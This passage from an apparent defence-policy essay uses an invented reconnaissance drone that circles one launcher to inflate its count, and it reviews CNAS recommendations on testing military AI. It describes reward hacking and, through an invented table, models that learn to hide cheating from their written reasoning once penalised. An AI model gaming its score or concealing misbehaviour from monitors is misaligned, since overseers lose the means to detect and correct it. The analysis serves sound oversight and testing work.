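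Restricted access is under similar pressure. CNAS notes that an intelligence program becomes more valuable with more data, and a cyber program with a direct internet connection, so users will want to relax the limits as models improve. Carlucci and colleagues found that the companies' published rules name an authority for widening a model's deployment but none for narrowing it. A military unit could avoid that omission by naming an officer who can withdraw a system's access without its users' agreement.

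### Remedies that work against each other

Better recognition software reduced version A's shortfall but increased version B's overcount. Greater capability can also cause problems when the goal is sound. In the US Army War College commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to it.

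Suppose a program makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 reports. Its operator distrusts it, checks every report and catches nine of the mistakes, so one gets through. An improved program makes only two mistakes per 100 reports, but the operator now checks just one report in ten. On average 1.8 mistakes get through, nearly twice as many as before. The better program is still worth having if the army keeps up the checking.

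Human approval depends on what the human can see. Annett and Giordano argue in *Losing the Loop* (National Defense University, 2026) that a system which ranks, filters and frames information partly determines the decision before a person makes it. They add that commanders may judge the results using data from the same system. If a commander bombs the launcher that version B was circling and sends the drone back to check, it will circle another launcher and report about 60 sightings again, so the strike will appear to have achieved nothing.

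More time to decide would not necessarily help. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its work tend to confirm the explanation, and that even careful reviewers can do this. Looking at the photographs before seeing the drone's labels would help an operator catch mislabelled targets. But to discover that 60 photographs show the same launcher, the operator would need their coordinates or a second source, such as another drone.

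Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. The number of launchers in a valley is a puzzle, so a commander can check a count against a second source. The enemy's intentions may be a mystery, and a commander cannot check a prediction of them in the same way. Even a failed plan may have been the best one available. Approval is therefore a weaker safeguard for software that writes plans than for software that identifies vehicles.

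Penalties can also backfire. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write that they intend to deceive the user or get round an instruction. CNAS warns that training a model to stop writing such things may hide the problem without removing it, especially if the training is aggressive. A buyer who rejects any model that writes them gives developers an incentive to train this way.

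In an invented example, a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning on eight of them. After its developer penalises those mentions, the model cheats on nine tasks and mentions it on one.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model cheats | 10 | 9 |
| Cheating that its reasoning reveals | 8 | 1 |
| Cheating that its reasoning conceals | 2 | 8 |

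A buyer who counted only the admissions would see them fall from eight to one, an apparent improvement, although the model cheats almost as often and is much harder to catch. Correcting the mistakes that version A makes in smoke does not carry this risk, because that drone has no intentions to conceal.

CNAS describes research in which models were told during training that reward hacking was acceptable. These models did not go on to misbehave more widely, and developers could then deal with the reward hacking itself through later instructions. This complicates checks on training history, because an inspector who found that a developer had permitted cheating might reject a model that the permission had made safer. Inspectors therefore need to know the research as well as have access to the training records.

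### Two test plans for the same money

Suppose the army has $600,000 to test its drones and two teams propose different plans. One team's weather plan pays for 120 flights at $5,000 each, split equally between clear air, smoke and rain. Testers measure how often the software confirms a launcher that the camera has photographed. Fuel trucks stand beside the launchers on every flight, as they did in training.

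The goal plan funds only 40 flights, all in clear air. Each flight costs $15,000 because a survey crew has to position the vehicles and record their locations. Testers count how many different launchers the drone finds. On half the flights, the crew parks the trucks a mile away.

The army tests four drones. The fourth is version B with a partly successful repair. Its developers changed the score so that each launcher counts once, but in smoke the software cannot tell launchers apart and counts repeat sightings as new launchers. The drone has therefore learned to search properly in clear air and to circle in smoke.

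| Drone | Weather plan | Goal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Finds the weakness in smoke | Passes it, with 19 of 20 launchers found |
| Version B | Finds the weakness in smoke, misses the circling | Finds the circling, misses the weakness in smoke |
| Truck-following drone | Finds the weakness in smoke, misses the truck-following | Finds the truck-following, misses the weakness in smoke |
| Partly repaired version B | Finds the weakness in smoke, misses the circling | Passes it |

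Neither plan catches the fourth drone's circling, because the fault appears only when testers fly the drone in smoke and count launchers in the same test. The weather plan covers flying in smoke and the goal plan covers counting launchers, so even an army that paid for both would miss the problem.

A mixed plan does better for the same $600,000. It has 60 weather flights and 20 surveyed flights, ten of them in smoke and some in each kind of weather with the trucks moved. This would catch every fault in the table. Surveyed flights can be few because a drone that always circles will circle on the first one. But with 80 flights in total instead of 120, the chance of missing a random fault that affects 3 percent of flights rises from about 3 percent to 9 percent.

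The mixed plan works partly because the testers already know to move the trucks. Real testers would have to search the training photographs for anything that always appears beside a launcher, so they would need access to the training history before they designed the flights. Even then, they could miss a pattern. A more advanced system might also recognise the surveyed flights as tests, which none of these drones can do.

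### The recommendations of *Off Target*

CNAS wants national security agencies to treat alignment and reliability as separate but related problems whenever they buy, test or deploy AI. Its recommendations are meant partly to help agencies carry out the 2026 defence act, including the assessment framework in Section 1533, the steering committee in Section 1535, and the requirement in Section 6603 that the intelligence agencies set standards for testing AI before they buy it.

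CNAS recommends that agencies hire alignment specialists and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the US government, study alignment and strategic deception. CNAS also wants the government to clear outside experts in advance and keep them on standby through contracts with AI developers. These experts could help quickly in a crisis, but they might have to judge their own employers' models, so the government would need enough staff of its own to question their advice.

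CNAS proposes testing models in realistic copies of military systems and operating conditions, like the simulated networks cyber forces practise on. Researchers have done little work on whether a military setting makes models more likely to misbehave. CNAS suspects it might, because war produces unfamiliar situations and training data contains many stories about military AI turning on its operators. It also recommends exercises to check whether an agency's safeguards would detect and contain a model working against its users.

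Under other proposals, agencies would pay for independent evaluators, because developers have conflicts of interest and different evaluators catch different problems. Agencies would also support cryptographic methods that let a developer prove claims about a model's training without revealing trade secrets. For sensitive work, CNAS suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that agencies can use one company's model to check another's.

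The last suggestion is useful only if the models make different mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as models grow larger and more capable. If so, a second supplier would add less protection than it appears to, and an agency should test how often both models miss the same fault.

CNAS also wants federal research agencies to fund basic work on alignment, which companies may neglect because of competition. It does not rank its proposals or estimate their costs. Most are designed for the most advanced models, and none includes having the buyer compare a system's training score with its mission. That comparison would be an easy way to catch version B, and a buyer could make it without cryptography if the contract required the developer to disclose the score.

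### Does safety engineering already cover this?

The Pentagon already has a general method for dealing with hazards. Its standard *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, covers hardware and software from design to disposal. The online standards library EverySpec lists it as active in its entry *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*. Engineers identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and check that the reductions worked. An official with the right authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

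The standard defines a causal factor as "one or several mechanisms that trigger the hazard". A badly chosen training score fits that definition, just as a broken wire does. A safety engineer could reasonably argue that the Pentagon should apply its existing standard properly before creating a new category for wrong goals.

This is a good argument against creating a separate bureaucracy, but a definition that lets engineers list a wrong goal does not help them find one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that traditional methods, which analyse how each component of a system might fail, miss hazards that come from the way components interact. In clear air, version B's camera, software and flight control all work, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would find nothing broken.

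The method that paper recommends, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), instead examines the instructions that pass down through a system and the information that comes back up. An engineer using it would ask what the commander learns from the drone, and might notice that the number of sightings can differ from the number of launchers. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA with little adaptation. They also used a method that looks for harm from ordinary variations in people's work, but they acknowledge that it assumes nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls. A model that adapted its behaviour to avoid its monitors would violate that assumption.

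The standard's purpose is also narrower than a commander's. The Department of Defense wrote it to prevent accidental death, injury, illness and damage, including damage to the environment. The standard would cover Version B's false count if engineers showed that the count could lead to such harm, for example if a convoy was sent past launchers the drone never looked for. It might not cover the count if the only result was 59 wasted missiles.

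### Does talk of rogue AI distract from unreliable systems?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, make a more political objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced precise engineering terms with vague talk of alignment and capabilities, and that this helps unreliable systems enter military use. They want elected representatives and other public bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they say happened with nuclear power.

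One established scale assigns safety functions to four integrity levels. The strictest level allows a function to fail at most 0.01 percent of the times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to 10 percent. On this scale, the 5 percent miss rate of the drone's version A in clear weather would meet only the loosest level, and its 40 percent miss rate in smoke would meet none.

Khlaaf and West also argue that general benchmarks are little help in assessing a particular weapon, just as aviation authorities do not certify a "generic" vehicle. They point to Israel's use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. A mistranslation can get someone killed even if no AI is pursuing a goal of its own.

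Khlaaf and West are right that tests should be specific to the mission, and this would help with wrong goals too. But even with a strict threshold, testers still need to count the right thing. If they counted photographs, version B would earn the same rating as version A in clear air. Khlaaf and West also dismiss concern about models acting autonomously as speculative, which was easier to argue in April 2025 than it is now, after AI agents from several companies have broken into real computer systems.

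Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about one kind of AI risk reduces concern about another. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its immediate harms, its benefits or nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after statistical correction. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

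Those results concern members of the public, who can worry about two things at once, whereas a defence ministry has to divide a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in the distraction argument itself, because its supporters need to show both that talk of catastrophe causes effects such as extra hype and investment, and that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The Senate testimony from 2017 to 2025 gives little sign of such distraction, since witnesses discussed brittleness at length and proposed no specific test for a wrong goal.

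Part of the dispute comes from treating "wrong goal" as another name for catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others, but separating failures by cause does not require such a boundary. Version B has a wrong goal and might only waste missiles. The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003 killed 31 people, although no wrong goal was involved.

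### Is brittleness reason enough to hold back?

In *The Case for Caution* (2025), Morgan Plummer, a former defence official, argues that the Pentagon should not reorganise itself around AI until the technology is more dependable. He describes a test in which marines hid in a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. He also recalls that in the 1950s the US Army reorganised its units for nuclear battlefields, found them too small for sustained combat and had to undo the change.

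Plummer wants AI systems tested under deception, jamming and cyberattack. He would also keep any AI system out of the chain of decisions leading to a strike until independent testers had tried to break it. This rule would keep both brittle weapons and weapons with the wrong goal out of service. Officials could apply it without settling any argument about alignment, because a weapon too brittle to use would be rejected whether or not it also had the wrong goal.

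This protection lasts only while the system is brittle. Plummer would speed up adoption once the infrastructure is ready, troops are confident and the technology is as reliable as possible. Version B could meet those conditions if engineers improved its software, since its users already like its results. The army would then relax its limits just as the drone became better at inflating its count. Plummer also recommends using AI now for intelligence and data analysis, where an unarmed system with a wrong goal could mislead a commander even though it is outside the chain Plummer wants to protect.

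### When treating the failures as one does harm

Conflating the two risks is harmless when officials would make the same decision whatever the cause. An officer should ground a drone that has just fired at a friendly vehicle before anyone knows why. Weapons locks, secure off switches and a second source of information are useful against both risks. A minister can refuse to buy a system because it is "unreliable" without saying which fault it has. A broad term may even help in an early incident report, since a soldier who had to choose a category might choose the wrong one or not report at all.

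Confusing the two risks starts to cost money when an official has to choose a repair. Suppose better recognition software for version B costs $1 million and correcting its score costs $50,000, including retraining. An official who thinks the drone is only brittle would buy the software and make the false count worse. The official should correct the score first, and the software would then be worth buying.

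Tests go wrong in the same way. An official who believes that robustness covers everything will pay for tests in more kinds of weather and with more decoys, while testers still measure success the old way. Conversely, if the army suspected a hidden goal whenever a drone missed a launcher, it could spend months studying version A's training score when it needed photographs taken in smoke. After the Minab strike, a search for rogue AI could likewise distract investigators from the outdated target record and the warnings that staff reportedly ignored.
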